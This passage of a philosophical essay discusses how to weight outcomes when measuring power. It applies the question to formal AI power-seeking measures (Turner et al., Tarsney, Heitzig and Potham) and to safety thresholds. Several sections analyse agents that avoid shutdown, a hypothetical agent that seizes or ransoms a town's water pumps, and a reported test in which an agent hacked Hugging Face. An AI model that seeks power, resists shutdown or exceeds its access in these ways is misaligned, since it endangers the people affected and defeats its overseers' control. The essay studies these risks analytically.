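The clinic's weight of 50 is a total for the whole town, and very different situations could produce it. Closing the clinic might make 1,000 residents drive slightly further for their appointments, with each resident adding 0.05 to the total. Or most residents might hardly notice, but ten patients would lose a treatment they need every week, with each patient adding 5, which also makes 50.

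Lukes says that someone who can affect your central interests has more power in relation to you than someone who can affect you only superficially. This helps when both agents affect the same person, but it doesn't show how many slightly longer drives are equivalent to one lost treatment, and Lukes leaves that question open.

Many people would resist the idea that any number of longer drives could matter as much as ten people losing treatment. They might ignore any effect that matters less than 1 to the person affected. The closure then has a weight of 0 if it only lengthens drives, and 50 if it deprives ten people of treatment. Each permit still counts, because it matters 1 to its applicant. So P leads by 12 to 0 in the first case, and Q leads by 25 to 12 in the second.

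Under this rule, however, the longer drives would count for nothing even if they made 1,000 people worse off by 0.99 each. Small effects can also add up. An official who could impose twenty separate inconveniences on the same 1,000 people, each making them worse off by 0.05, could make every one of them worse off by 1. The official's total is 0 if we apply the rule to each decision separately and 1,000 if we apply it to all of them together, so the total again depends on how we describe what the official does. We can avoid this by adding up everything an agent could do to each person before applying the rule, but the total would still jump suddenly when the effect on a person reaches 1.

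Another method is to square each person's loss before adding. The longer drives then count for 1,000 × 0.0025 = 2.5, and the lost treatments for 10 × 25 = 250. Large losses get extra weight, small ones still count for something, and there is no cutoff at which the total jumps. But squaring is as arbitrary as ignoring effects below 1, because we could equally well cube the losses, and the meaning of "power" doesn't determine which is right.

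Lukes says that the concept of power supplies no decision rules for any of the questions he raises on page 83. Two people could agree about what Q can do, whom it would affect and how badly, understand the word "power" in the same way, and still disagree about whether Q has more power than P. On Lukes's view, we can answer such questions only by relying on conventions, a background theory we already hold, or the details of the particular case.

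This seems right, though the concept of power does rule out some answers. Q can't lose power by gaining an ability, and his power can't depend on how many names we give to a single closure. But several rules meet both conditions, so we need something besides the concept of power to choose among them.

Dahl's practice of studying issues that affect large numbers of citizens is a convention. It favours breadth and lets researchers compare results from different cities, but someone who cares more about the ten patients has no reason to adopt it. A background theory would supply a reason. Utilitarians think only the total matters, so they would treat the longer drives and the lost treatments alike. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. They would first ask how well off these people are, and might care more about the drives if the 1,000 were destitute and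 the ten were rich. Others would compare the people affected one at a time and say no number of drivers can outweigh a patient, because no single driver has as strong a complaint as the patient.

These theories are about how to judge outcomes, and they bear on power only because we have decided to weigh abilities by how much their outcomes matter. Some purposes don't require a moral theory. For example, a campaigner who needs a thousand signatures against the closure should care about how many people it would annoy, while a lawyer looking for clients with a strong claim for damages should care about how much each person would lose.

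Choosing a rule case by case allows for such differences, but if we choose after seeing what each rule implies about P and Q, we may pick the one that confirms what we already believed. It is safer to choose the rule first or to report the result under several rules.

### Comparing one person's interests with another's

All of these sums only work if we can measure different people's interests on the same scale, which some economists have doubted. We can observe that a patient would give up one holiday to keep the clinic and that an applicant would give up two to get a permit, but holidays may matter more to one of them than to the other. If we doubled every number that represents the patient's interests, the numbers would fit her choices equally well, so we can't tell from her choices alone which numbers are right.

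One response is to give each resident the same total weight to distribute, say 1. Suppose the ten patients put all of theirs on the clinic, the twelve applicants put all of theirs on their own permits, and nobody else cares about either. Q's total is then 0.5 × 10 = 5, and P leads with 12. This method still compares people's interests, and not very plausibly, even though giving everyone an equal say looks fair. It assumes that what matters most to one person matters just as much as what matters most to another, so a patient who might die without treatment counts the same as someone who wants a bigger kitchen.

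Measuring welfare helps somewhat, because doctors can estimate how many months of good health different people would lose, and they don't have to look into anyone's mind to do it. A month of good health may not be worth the same to everyone, but people compare one another's interests all the time, as when a nurse decides which patient to see first, and they are often confident about large differences. To rank P and Q, we only need to know whether the clinic matters more than 24 times as much as a permit. We can be sure it does if ten people would probably die without the clinic, but we may not be able to say if it mostly treats colds.

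### When to leave two agents unranked

Suppose we conclude that any weight for the clinic between 30 and 80 is reasonable. Q's total could then be anything from 15 to 40. We don't know how much more power he has than P, but we know that he has more, since every reasonable weight gives him more than 12. If we thought that any weight from 10 to 80 was reasonable, his total could be anything from 5 to 40. Then we should leave the two officials unranked, unless the purpose of the comparison gives us a reason to narrow the range.

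Leaving P and Q unranked is different from calling them equal. If they had exactly equal power, giving P one more permit to decide would put her ahead. But 13 still falls between 5 and 40, so P and Q remain unranked even with the extra permit.

We should also separate disagreement about weights from ignorance of the facts. Suppose everyone agrees that the clinic's weight is 50, but nobody knows whether Q's chance of closing it is 0.1 or 0.9. His total could be 5 or 45, so we can't yet say who has more power. Here we should find out more, perhaps by asking the other board members how they would vote. But if people dispute the weights because they disagree about whose losses matter more, we could know everything about the board and still be unable to rank the officials.

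Sometimes we can rank two agents even if people agree only on the *order* of importance. Suppose everyone in the town thinks the clinic matters most, then the school, the bridge and the market, but they can't agree on numerical weights. The mayor and the owner of the local newspaper have different chances of getting their way on each.

| Issue, most important first | Mayor's chance | Owner's chance | Mayor's running total | Owner's running total |
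|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| School | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Market | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

An inclusion comparison fails here because the owner has a better chance on the school and the bridge. But the mayor's running total is higher in every row, so the formula puts the mayor ahead under any weights that respect the order. We can build any such set of weights by giving some weight to the clinic alone, some equally to the clinic and the school, some equally to the top three issues, and some equally to all four. The mayor leads on each part, and so leads on their sum.

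The same test fails for P and Q. If the clinic comes first, Q leads after one issue by 0.5 to 0, but P overtakes him as soon as we add a permit. To rank them, we therefore need at least a rough idea of *how much* more the clinic matters than each permit.

The more sets of weights we accept as reasonable, the fewer pairs of agents we can rank. Some formal definitions of power also leave pairs unranked. If we accepted every possible set, one agent would rank above another only if its chance of success was at least as good on every issue and better on some, which is the inclusion comparison with chances added. If we accept only one set, we can compare every pair, but anyone who rejects those weights can reject the whole ranking. We should exclude a set of weights for reasons that don't depend on the result, for instance because it reflects only what the holder wants or because the holder has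 manipulated the people who supplied it, and not just because it leaves P and Q unranked.

People sometimes have to act before they can settle the weights. If the council has money to audit only one official and can't say whether P or Q has more power, it could consider whose decisions are harder to reverse. An applicant whom P wrongly refuses can apply again next year, but a clinic that Q closes may lose its doctors for good. The council could audit Q for that reason without claiming that he has more power overall.

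## What formal measures of an AI agent's power use in place of importance

Researchers who worry about advanced AI often argue that an AI agent is likely to seek power whatever its final goals, because power helps with almost any goal. This is one form of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want the same useful means, such as money, information and staying switched on. To test the argument, we need a definition of power that doesn't depend on the agent's own goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes Gallow's warning that if "power" just means being able to pursue your own ends effectively and without giving anything up, it is trivially true that power is useful.

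Weights based on people's interests don't show what an agent with unknown goals would prefer to control. Suppose one agent runs a lift that can stop at three floors, and another runs the valve on a town's reservoir, which it can open or close. The townspeople would say the second agent has far more power. But an agent with unknown goals might care about lifts and not about water, in which case it would rather run the lift. Formal measures of power therefore need something else in place of importance weights.

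### Average attainable reward

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proposed a measure that later work has often built on. They use the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states of its environment and a reward function gives each state a number. The reward function represents the agent's goal. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do on average across many reward functions:

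POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's current state, *R* is a reward function, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. E means the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution *D*. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step the agent waits. *V*(*s*, *γ*) is the largest discounted total of rewards the agent could collect from *s* onwards if *R* were its goal. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over already being in *s*. Multiplying by (1 − *γ*)/*γ* turns the total into an average per step.

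Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and the agent has to leave a state with reward 0.5 for one of two others, with rewards 0.3 and 0.8, where it will stay. It does best by choosing the second, for a discounted total of 0.5 + 7.2 = 7.7. Subtracting 0.5 and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.8, the reward of the better state. To find the agent's POWER, we repeat this for every reward function in *D* and take the average. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, the average is 1/2 when the agent has one state to move to, 2/3 when it can choose between two, and 3/4 when it can choose among three.

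The lift therefore gives an agent POWER of 3/4 and the valve 2/3. In simple cases like this, the measure produces the same ranking as a raw count, the rule that Pattanaik and Xu's theorem singled out. An older measure called empowerment is even closer to a count, because in a world without chance it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

But *D* can also serve as importance weights. If we draw the rewards of the three floors from between 0 and 0.1, the lift's POWER falls to 0.075, while the valve's stays at 2/3. Suppose the valve then rusts open, leaving only one possible outcome, with a reward still drawn from between 0 and 1. The valve's POWER is now 0.5, more than six times the lift's, even though the agent running it can no longer change the outcome.

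The rusted valve scores so well because POWER includes rewards the agent would get anyway, which Brian Barry would call luck. We could correct for this by subtracting the average reward the agent would get by choosing at random. The rusted valve then scores 0, the lift 0.025 and the working valve about 0.17. These scores agree with what the townspeople would say, but only because we chose a distribution that makes water matter more than floors.

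In this theory, rewards represent what the *agent* might want, so giving the floors low rewards amounts to predicting that the agent won't care much about them. If we instead used a single reward function that represents the townspeople's interests, the agent's ability to close the valve and cut off their water would add nothing to its POWER. This is because POWER depends only on the best the agent could do under each reward function, and an open valve serves the townspeople best.

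Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the choice of distribution. If *D* rewards only being shut down, for example, a shut-down agent has the most POWER. They therefore also consider every way of rearranging which states get which rewards. Suppose an agent will end up either shut down or in one of two working states, and only one of the three carries a reward. Shutting down is best in one of the three possible arrangements, and staying on is best in the other two. They prove more generally that if state A offers a copy of everything state B offers, possibly with different outcomes, then at least as many rearrangements give A more POWER than B as give A less.

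"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concludes that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being shut down. The paper cautions that this doesn't prove superintelligent agents will seek power, partly because real agents rarely act optimally.

"Most" here means most of the rearrangements, each counted once. The equal weights therefore now apply to the agent's possible goals instead of to the outcomes. Turner and colleagues note that some goals may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

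Even with equal weights, an option with more POWER isn't always more likely to be chosen. In one example, an agent can take a route that leaves three endings open or one that leaves only two of those three. The first route leads to POWER of 3/4 and the second to 2/3. Yet the second is best for two-thirds of reward functions, because the first is longer and is best only when the agent prefers the third ending.

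An agent may also not know how to use its options. Some lottery ticket will win, so a perfect plan would include buying it, but it seems wrong to say that a customer has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the best possible plan with the best plan the agent knows about. An agent that could reach five endings but knows how to reach only three would then have a POWER of 3/4 rather than 5/6.

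### Larger sets of lotteries

Tarsney wanted a more general account than the existing theorems offered. He was responding partly to *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, in which Thorstad (2024) argued that these theorems give little support to fears of catastrophe. Tarsney drops the assumption that agents collect rewards at every step and considers only final outcomes. Each plan open to an agent gives every final outcome some probability, and he calls these probabilities together a lottery. On his account, an agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

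He describes four ways in which one set can be larger than another. For each, he asks which position a "random agent" would choose, meaning an agent whose goals we know almost nothing about. We assume only that it could have any goals except indifference between all outcomes, that it is no more likely to favour one outcome than another, and that it always maximises its expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

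| Relation | Position A gives more power than B if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery B offers, and more | is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | all B's lotteries lie inside A's set, away from its edge | almost certainly chooses A |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after we swap outcomes around | is at least as likely to choose A |
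| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after we swap outcomes around | is more likely to choose A |

Inclusion compares sets of lotteries by whether one contains the other. Tarsney uses it to explain why an agent might want to survive. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, over whatever happens without it. An agent that survives can usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Interiority is more demanding because it requires the agent's prospects to improve in every direction. Extra money or computing power might do this if it raised the agent's chance of achieving any goal it might have. An agent would then accept at least a small risk to get it.

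Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority rarely apply. The two permuted relations apply more often because they don't depend on *which* outcomes an agent can bring about. Tarsney argues that if we want to predict what an agent will do without knowing its goals, our measure of its power shouldn't depend on those goals, though he accepts that in ordinary speech "power" can mean the ability to get what you want.

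In the earlier example, suppose an agent can run either the lift or the valve, so there are five possible outcomes. Swapping "valve open" with "first floor" and "valve closed" with "second floor" turns the valve's outcomes into two of the lift's three, so by permuted inclusion the lift gives more power. Consistent with this, if the agent has a single favourite outcome, each of the five is equally likely to be it, so there is a 3/5 chance that the agent will choose the lift.

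Permuted inclusion doesn't always make the more powerful position the more likely choice. In Tarsney's example with three outcomes, an agent can go up and accept a single lottery, or go down and choose between two.

| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap outcomes 1 and 2, the "up" lottery becomes identical to the first option under "down". Going down therefore gives more power by permuted inclusion, since it offers this lottery and another. But outcome 3 has the same probability in every row, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers outcome 1 or outcome 2. It goes up if it prefers outcome 1, since both options under "down" make that outcome less likely, and goes down if it prefers outcome 2. A random agent is equally likely to prefer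 either, so it is no more likely to go down than up. The extra lottery increases power by this relation, but it is useful only to agents who would have gone down anyway.

### Positions that remain unranked

All four relations leave some positions unranked. Tarsney considers whether a single number could rank them all. For example, we could take every possible set of outcomes, find the highest probability the agent could achieve of getting an outcome in that set, and average these probabilities. He proves that no complete ranking, by this number or any other, can always match what random agents are likely to choose.

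His proof compares the power to rule out one outcome with the power to promote one. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

The average described above gives both positions the same score, 31/48, but an agent's choice between them depends on how easy it is to please. An agent that is easy to please might value three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It would always choose the first position, where ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected value of 1, over the second, where promoting a good outcome gives it 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It would always choose the second position, because promoting the good outcome gives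 it an expected value of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for ruling out a bad one. If we know only that the agent is no more likely to favour one outcome than another, we can't say which position it will probably choose.

We left officials P and Q unranked because reasonable people disagreed about how much a clinic matters. Here we can't rank some positions because we don't know what kind of goals the agent has, so learning how engineers train it could help. Tarsney concludes that any definition of power based on first principles alone will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

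This matters less if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such a position is close to the best for every agent, whether easy or hard to please, because no other position offers much that it lacks. Importance weights make little difference either, since near-absolute power includes control over both the lift and the valve. But Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what future AI agents will do if they have to compete in a world where nobody can hope for such power.

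Even absolute power can be trivial in a model with few outcomes. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power in Tarsney's sense, because the only outcomes in the example are pizzas. Whoever builds the model already judges importance when deciding which outcomes to include.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

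Heitzig and Potham measure the power of people rather than of the AI agent, because they want an AI system that protects and increases it. Their formula for one person's power is:

*I* = log₂(*C*₁^ζ + *C*₂^ζ + … + *C*ₙ^ζ)

Each *C* is the person's chance of attaining one of *n* possible goals if they pursue it, given how everyone else, including the AI, would behave. Goals that take longer to reach count for less. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, so that reliable abilities count for more. The suggested value is 2, which makes a 50% chance of attaining a goal count for a quarter as much as certainty. The logarithm expresses the result in bits, so a person who can attain twice as many goals with certainty as someone else has one more bit of power.

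This formula follows from several axioms, including neutrality, which requires a person's power to depend only on how many goals they can attain and with what chances, not on which goals these are. Someone who can attain eight trivial goals with certainty, such as humming any of eight tunes, therefore has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power, while someone who can attain only two goals with certainty, say getting clean water and seeing a doctor, has 1 bit.

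If we drop neutrality and multiply each term by an importance weight, the ranking can change. With a weight of 1 for each tune and 10 for each vital goal, the first person still has 3 bits, but the second has log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The rest of the derivation can stay mostly the same. For instance, Heitzig and Potham want a person's total power across two unconnected areas of life to be the sum of their power in each. This still holds if the weight for achieving two goals together is the product of their separate weights. A person with both sets of abilities then has log₂ 160, or about 7.3 bits.

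The paper treats goals alike for practical reasons. People's goals change, and an AI system can't reliably infer them from behaviour. The paper also points out that a list of fundamental human capabilities is hard to compile. Its approach is meant to make the system useful and safe using only a model of what people can do and how they would behave given various goals.

Counting the goals a person can attain captures how useful something is for reaching other goals, but not how much it matters for its own sake. The count still reflects some of what is important, because many important things are important partly as means to other goals. Suppose Maya can attain 1,024 goals with certainty, which gives her 10 bits of power. If an injury prevents her from pursuing half of them, she loses one bit, so the measure gives a lot of weight to her health even though nobody told the system that health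 matters. But if the AI prevents her from ever seeing her daughter again, and this affects only one of the 1,024 goals, she loses about 0.0014 bits, the same as if she could no longer hum a certain tune.

The count also depends on how finely we divide the goals. Heitzig and Potham admit that the measure may be distorted if some goals come in many more variations than others. As one alternative, they suggest treating every state in the AI's model of the world as a possible goal, but then the count depends on how finely the model divides states. If the model distinguishes a hundred colours of car but only two conditions of Maya's health, repainting cars will look like a large power.

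They also suggest that the system could start with no assumptions about people's goals and learn about them by observing people. To measure someone's power, it would replace the plain sum with an expectation, which weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it. With little learning, the system would simply try to give people more options, but as it learned more, it would behave like an assistant that helps them do what they seem to want.

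These weights measure how *likely* a person is to have a goal rather than how important the goal is. Suppose Maya has a 12 per cent chance of wanting to go to each of eight different cafés and a 4 per cent chance of wanting an ambulance, and she is certain to attain whichever she wants. She loses about 0.18 bits of power if the AI blocks the road to one café, but only about 0.06 if it blocks the ambulance. The AI would therefore protect her access to the café first. To avoid this, we could multiply each probability by how much the goal would matter to her if she had it.

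Learning from behaviour also brings back the problem of adapted preferences. Once families in the governor's province stopped trying to send their daughters to school, the system would treat closing the schools as only a small loss of power.

### Whether equal weights are a mistake

As with the actor and the tenants, the right weights depend on why we are asking. The triviality objection, that a raw count can rank a traffic engineer above a minister who can close every place of worship, doesn't defeat a measure meant to predict what an unknown agent will choose. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, it is reasonable to predict a 3/5 chance that it will choose the lift. Giving the valve more weight because people need water would make the prediction worse, since we would be assuming that the agent shares their concerns.

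The description objection is harder to answer. Suppose we divide "valve closed" into ten outcomes, by the minute in which the agent closes it. There are now eleven outcomes with the valve and three with the lift, so the same reasoning gives an 11/14 chance that the agent will choose the valve. Our prediction has reversed even though we have learned nothing new about the agent. So treating every outcome alike isn't enough, and we also need a reason to divide the outcomes one way rather than another.

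We also usually know something about an AI agent's goals, if only that its designers didn't choose them at random. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that real AI agents' goals will be anything like random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks language models understand morality well enough to make some of the feared goals unlikely. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer told only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. This is weak evidence, since what a model says it would do may differ from what an agent built on it does. But any reliable evidence about an agent's goals is a reason to replace equal weights with estimates of how likely each goal is.

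Thorstad also objects that even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A defender could reply that the agent's utility function already includes such concerns, so robbing the bank leads to an outcome the agent dislikes. But then we can no longer assume that the agent is as likely to favour one outcome as another.

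He adds that an argument for catastrophe has to show *how much* power agents would pursue, and how much this would harm humanity. Predicting which machine an agent will choose doesn't show this. In the example, an agent has a 2/5 chance of choosing the valve, and half of the agents that choose it would want it closed. To judge how worried the town should be, we have to weigh this 1/5 chance of losing its water by how much the loss would matter to its residents.

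The triviality objection has more force against Heitzig and Potham, because their measure is meant to guide what an AI system does to people. If the system had to choose between giving someone the eight tunes or water and a doctor, it would choose the tunes. We can be confident that a person needs water without knowing anything else about their goals, so not knowing what a particular person wants doesn't justify this choice. A system that protects people's power should at least give more weight to what almost everyone needs.

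## Whose interests to use when judging an AI system's power

When an AI system does something, it isn't always clear who is exercising power. Lukes ascribes power only to agents (2005, p. 72), and an AI system might be an agent, a tool that somebody uses, or part of a group that acts together. Morriss and Lukes developed their accounts for people and organisations. Nobody seems to have applied their weighting by importance to AI systems, so we have to work out how it would extend to them.

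### Whether the system or its operator holds the power

Tarsney describes artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. In 2025, he thought language models weren't particularly agentic on their own, but developers could build them into larger systems that were. In such a system, a user gives an objective in ordinary language, the model makes a plan, and software carries it out automatically and adjusts it as results come in.

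Suppose an AI system could shut off the pumps that supply a town's water. To find out who has this power, we can ask whose wishes would decide the outcome. If the system would shut off the pumps whenever its operator told it to, the operator has the power, and the system is one of the operator's means, as soldiers and weapons are for a state. If the system could shut off the pumps against the operator's wishes, the system has the power. Both can be true, since a system that obeys today might be able to act alone if its goals changed. Sometimes the two have the power only together. For example, the system might need a password that only the operator knows, while the operator couldn't use the password without the system's skills.

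An operator may also have the power to prevent what its system does. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions OpenAI's disclosure that an autonomous AI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The break-in didn't depend on OpenAI wanting it, so it makes sense to say the agent had the power to break in. But OpenAI could have kept the agent off the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now thinks that developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access.

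Lukes's restriction implies that a system that isn't an agent has no power, however much damage it does. A fault in ordinary pump software could leave the town without water, but under this restriction neither the fault nor a drought has any power. The townspeople would still have reason to fear the fault, and they could usefully ask who has the power to fix it.

We should also decide at the start whether to compare systems alone or together with their operators. If an operator could seize the pumps only by using the system, adding the operator's total to the system's would count the same ability twice.

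### Two office systems and a town's water

Suppose a company uses two AI agents, S and T, for office work. S can complete 200 tasks. T can complete only 19, but it also has a 0.1 chance of taking over the town's water pumps if it tries. Each would be certain to succeed if it tried to keep one log file on the company's server unaltered. We can multiply and add as we did for officials P and Q, using three different sets of weights.

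| Whose weights | Each task | The pumps | The log file | Total for S | Total for T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 1 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 19 |
| The town's residents | 0.01 | 500 | 0 | 2 | about 50 |
| A system that cares only about the log file | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

S has far more power than T under the company's weights, far less under the residents' weights, and the same amount when the weights are based on the goal of protecting the log file. These results can differ even if everyone is right about what S and T can do.

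The residents' ranking doesn't depend on exact numbers. S can complete 181 more tasks than T, but T has a one-in-ten chance of taking over the pumps, so T has more power if the pumps matter more than 1,810 times as much as a task. Most people who drink the water would probably agree that they do. With the residents' own weights, T leads as long as its chance of taking over the pumps is above about 0.4 per cent, so the ranking would hold even if engineers had overestimated that chance twentyfold.

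### The system's own goals

Weights based on a system's own goals help predict what it will seek. If T cares only about the log file and can already protect it for certain, it has no reason to take over the pumps. But if T had only a 0.9 chance of protecting the file, and could raise that to 0.95 by holding the town's water to ransom, it would have a reason to take them over. When we don't know a system's goals, we can fall back on measures like Tarsney's, which compare positions without assuming particular goals.

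Weighting outcomes by an AI system's own goals is a poor guide to how dangerous the system is. Any system that can certainly keep a log file unaltered has full power when judged by that goal, even if it can do nothing else and couldn't hurt anybody. A system whose only goal was to find the largest prime number would have no power by its own goals, because there is no largest prime, but it might still take over a town's power station to run more computers for its search.

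As with Piet's greed, the rating can change while the abilities stay the same. If engineers retrained this system to care only about the log file, its power as measured by its own goals would rise from zero to the maximum, but it could still take over the power station, as it could before.

### The operator's or user's interests

Weighting outcomes by the operator's interests measures how useful a system is to the operator. A company that can afford only one of S and T should use its own weights to choose between them, just as the actor should use hers when deciding whether to approach Hana.

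However, the people a system works for may want different things from it. CNA reports that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values. The foundational value is faithfulness to human intent, which requires models to understand what users, developers and OpenAI itself intend and value. An employee may want S to write a customer a frank apology, while the company wants it to admit nothing. If S always follows the company's wishes, it is less useful to the employee. OpenAI's other values include minimising harm and respecting human agency, so OpenAI doesn't treat usefulness as the only standard either.

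The company's weights don't reflect the danger to the town, because the company gains nothing by controlling the pumps. If the weights also include the company's losses, the total no longer measures usefulness alone. Suppose the company would have to pay damages if T seized the pumps, and this would be as bad for it as losing the value of 3,000 tasks. If we give the pumps a weight of 3,000, T's total rises to 319, which is higher than S's, although T is no more useful than before. Importance weights count harm as well as benefit, so a measure of usefulness should include only outcomes the operator would want.

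The same ability can make a system both useful and dangerous. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said its researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox browser flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity. It also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Security teams value these abilities because they can fix the flaws before attackers find them, and a thief would value them as a way to break into computers before the flaws are fixed. GPT-6 Cyber would therefore rank above a model that could find only trivial flaws, whether the weights are based on the customers' interests or on those of people whose computers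 are at risk.

### The interests of the people affected

If we weight outcomes by the interests of the people they affect, we measure how much a system could do to them or for them. This seems the natural way to extend Lukes's account to AI, and people usually want to know this when they ask whether a system is too powerful. But to judge how dangerous a system is, we should count only the harm it could do. A system that could only purify the town's water in an emergency might get as high a total as T without being dangerous.

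Even then, the total doesn't show how likely the harm is. T's total of about 50 depends on what would happen if it tried to take over the pumps. If the chance that it ever tries is one in a thousand, the expected loss to residents is 0.05, less than the 0.19 they gain from its office work. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected loss is 0.5, and they would be better off without T.

To decide whether to put up with T, the town therefore has to estimate T's goals, which may be very hard. OpenAI says in its account of managing risk that it can't yet fully rely on alignment (a model having the aims its developers intend) to prevent harm. A measure of power is useful here because it shows how much harm a wrong estimate could do. A mistake about T's goals could leave the residents without water, while the same mistake about S would do them little harm.

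Whether we understand people's interests as preferences, welfare or well-being may matter more than usual for AI systems, because a system that talks with residents every day may influence what they want. If T persuaded residents that only bottled water was worth having, weighting by preferences would understate T's power, as it did with the governor and the schools. The residents would still need the pumps for washing and putting out fires, so we should weight by welfare instead.

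### The system's own welfare

Some AI systems might have experiences that are good or bad for them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said it remains "highly uncertain" about their moral status. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, the company updated its usage policy, effective 12 November 2026, to prohibit sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. Since August 2025, it had also let some of them end a small number of persistently abusive conversations. If Claude can suffer, this ability may matter a great deal to it, but it would add very little to Claude's power as judged by the user's interests.

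Weighting a system's abilities by its own welfare shows how far it can look after itself. Morriss's evaluative purpose includes a similar question about how far citizens can meet their own needs. A system that can suffer has a stronger claim to protection from others if it can't protect itself. To judge what we owe it, we would also need to know what others can do to it. A model might be able to leave an abusive conversation but have no way to stop its developer from putting it through a million more.

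This standard is a poor measure of danger. A system with no experiences would get a total of zero even if it could poison a city. A system could also get a high total without threatening anyone, if it had complete control over its own experiences but no influence on anything else.

In the comparison of Hana and Piet, it seemed best to count the holder equally with the other affected people. If T has welfare, fairness suggests counting it too, but we would have to decide how many individuals it counts as. Suppose T runs as 10,000 copies in a town of 5,000 people. If each copy counts as much as a resident, T's power over its own working conditions could outweigh its power over the town's water. Until we know whether the copies have separate interests, or any at all, it seems safer to report what T can do to people separately from what it can do to itself.

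### Safety thresholds as importance weights

AI developers already have to decide which of their models' abilities matter most. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published ability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. We can interpret these thresholds as a crude form of importance weighting, in which a few abilities get a large weight and the rest get none, although neither company presents them as a measure of power.

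OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. The company was rewriting it in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts under the 2025 version only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Severity is close to what we call importance to the people affected, and plausibility resembles the chance of success in our formula. But measurability and novelty have little to do with importance, because an old danger, or one that nobody can measure, may be just as bad for the people it harms.

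On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to break into many well-defended systems, without human direction at every stage. This ability would add very little to a raw count of what Astra can do, but it was enough to require stronger safeguards under the framework.

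The words "with the right tools and access" show that OpenAI was assessing what Morriss calls ability, which covers a range of circumstances. A sealed test environment limits what Astra is able to do there, but doesn't change its rating. Ignoring the environment's limits is sensible if people might later use the model somewhere less secure.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, deals with catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defines as the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as threats to humanity's existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. One threshold covers systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Another covers systems that could stand in for the few experts able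 to develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. In both cases, a user and a system hold the power together. A separate threshold covers actions a system might take by itself, such as sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

The remaining threshold concerns research that could threaten international security or rapidly change the balance of power between countries. For now, Anthropic assesses only research on AI. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI capabilities improving twice as fast as before, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. At that rate, one year brings two years' normal progress. If a normal year's progress has the same effect as using nine times as much computing power, a year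 at the doubled rate has the effect of using 81 times as much (9 × 9).

Faster research doesn't harm anyone in itself. Anthropic gives it weight because it could make all the other dangers develop very quickly.

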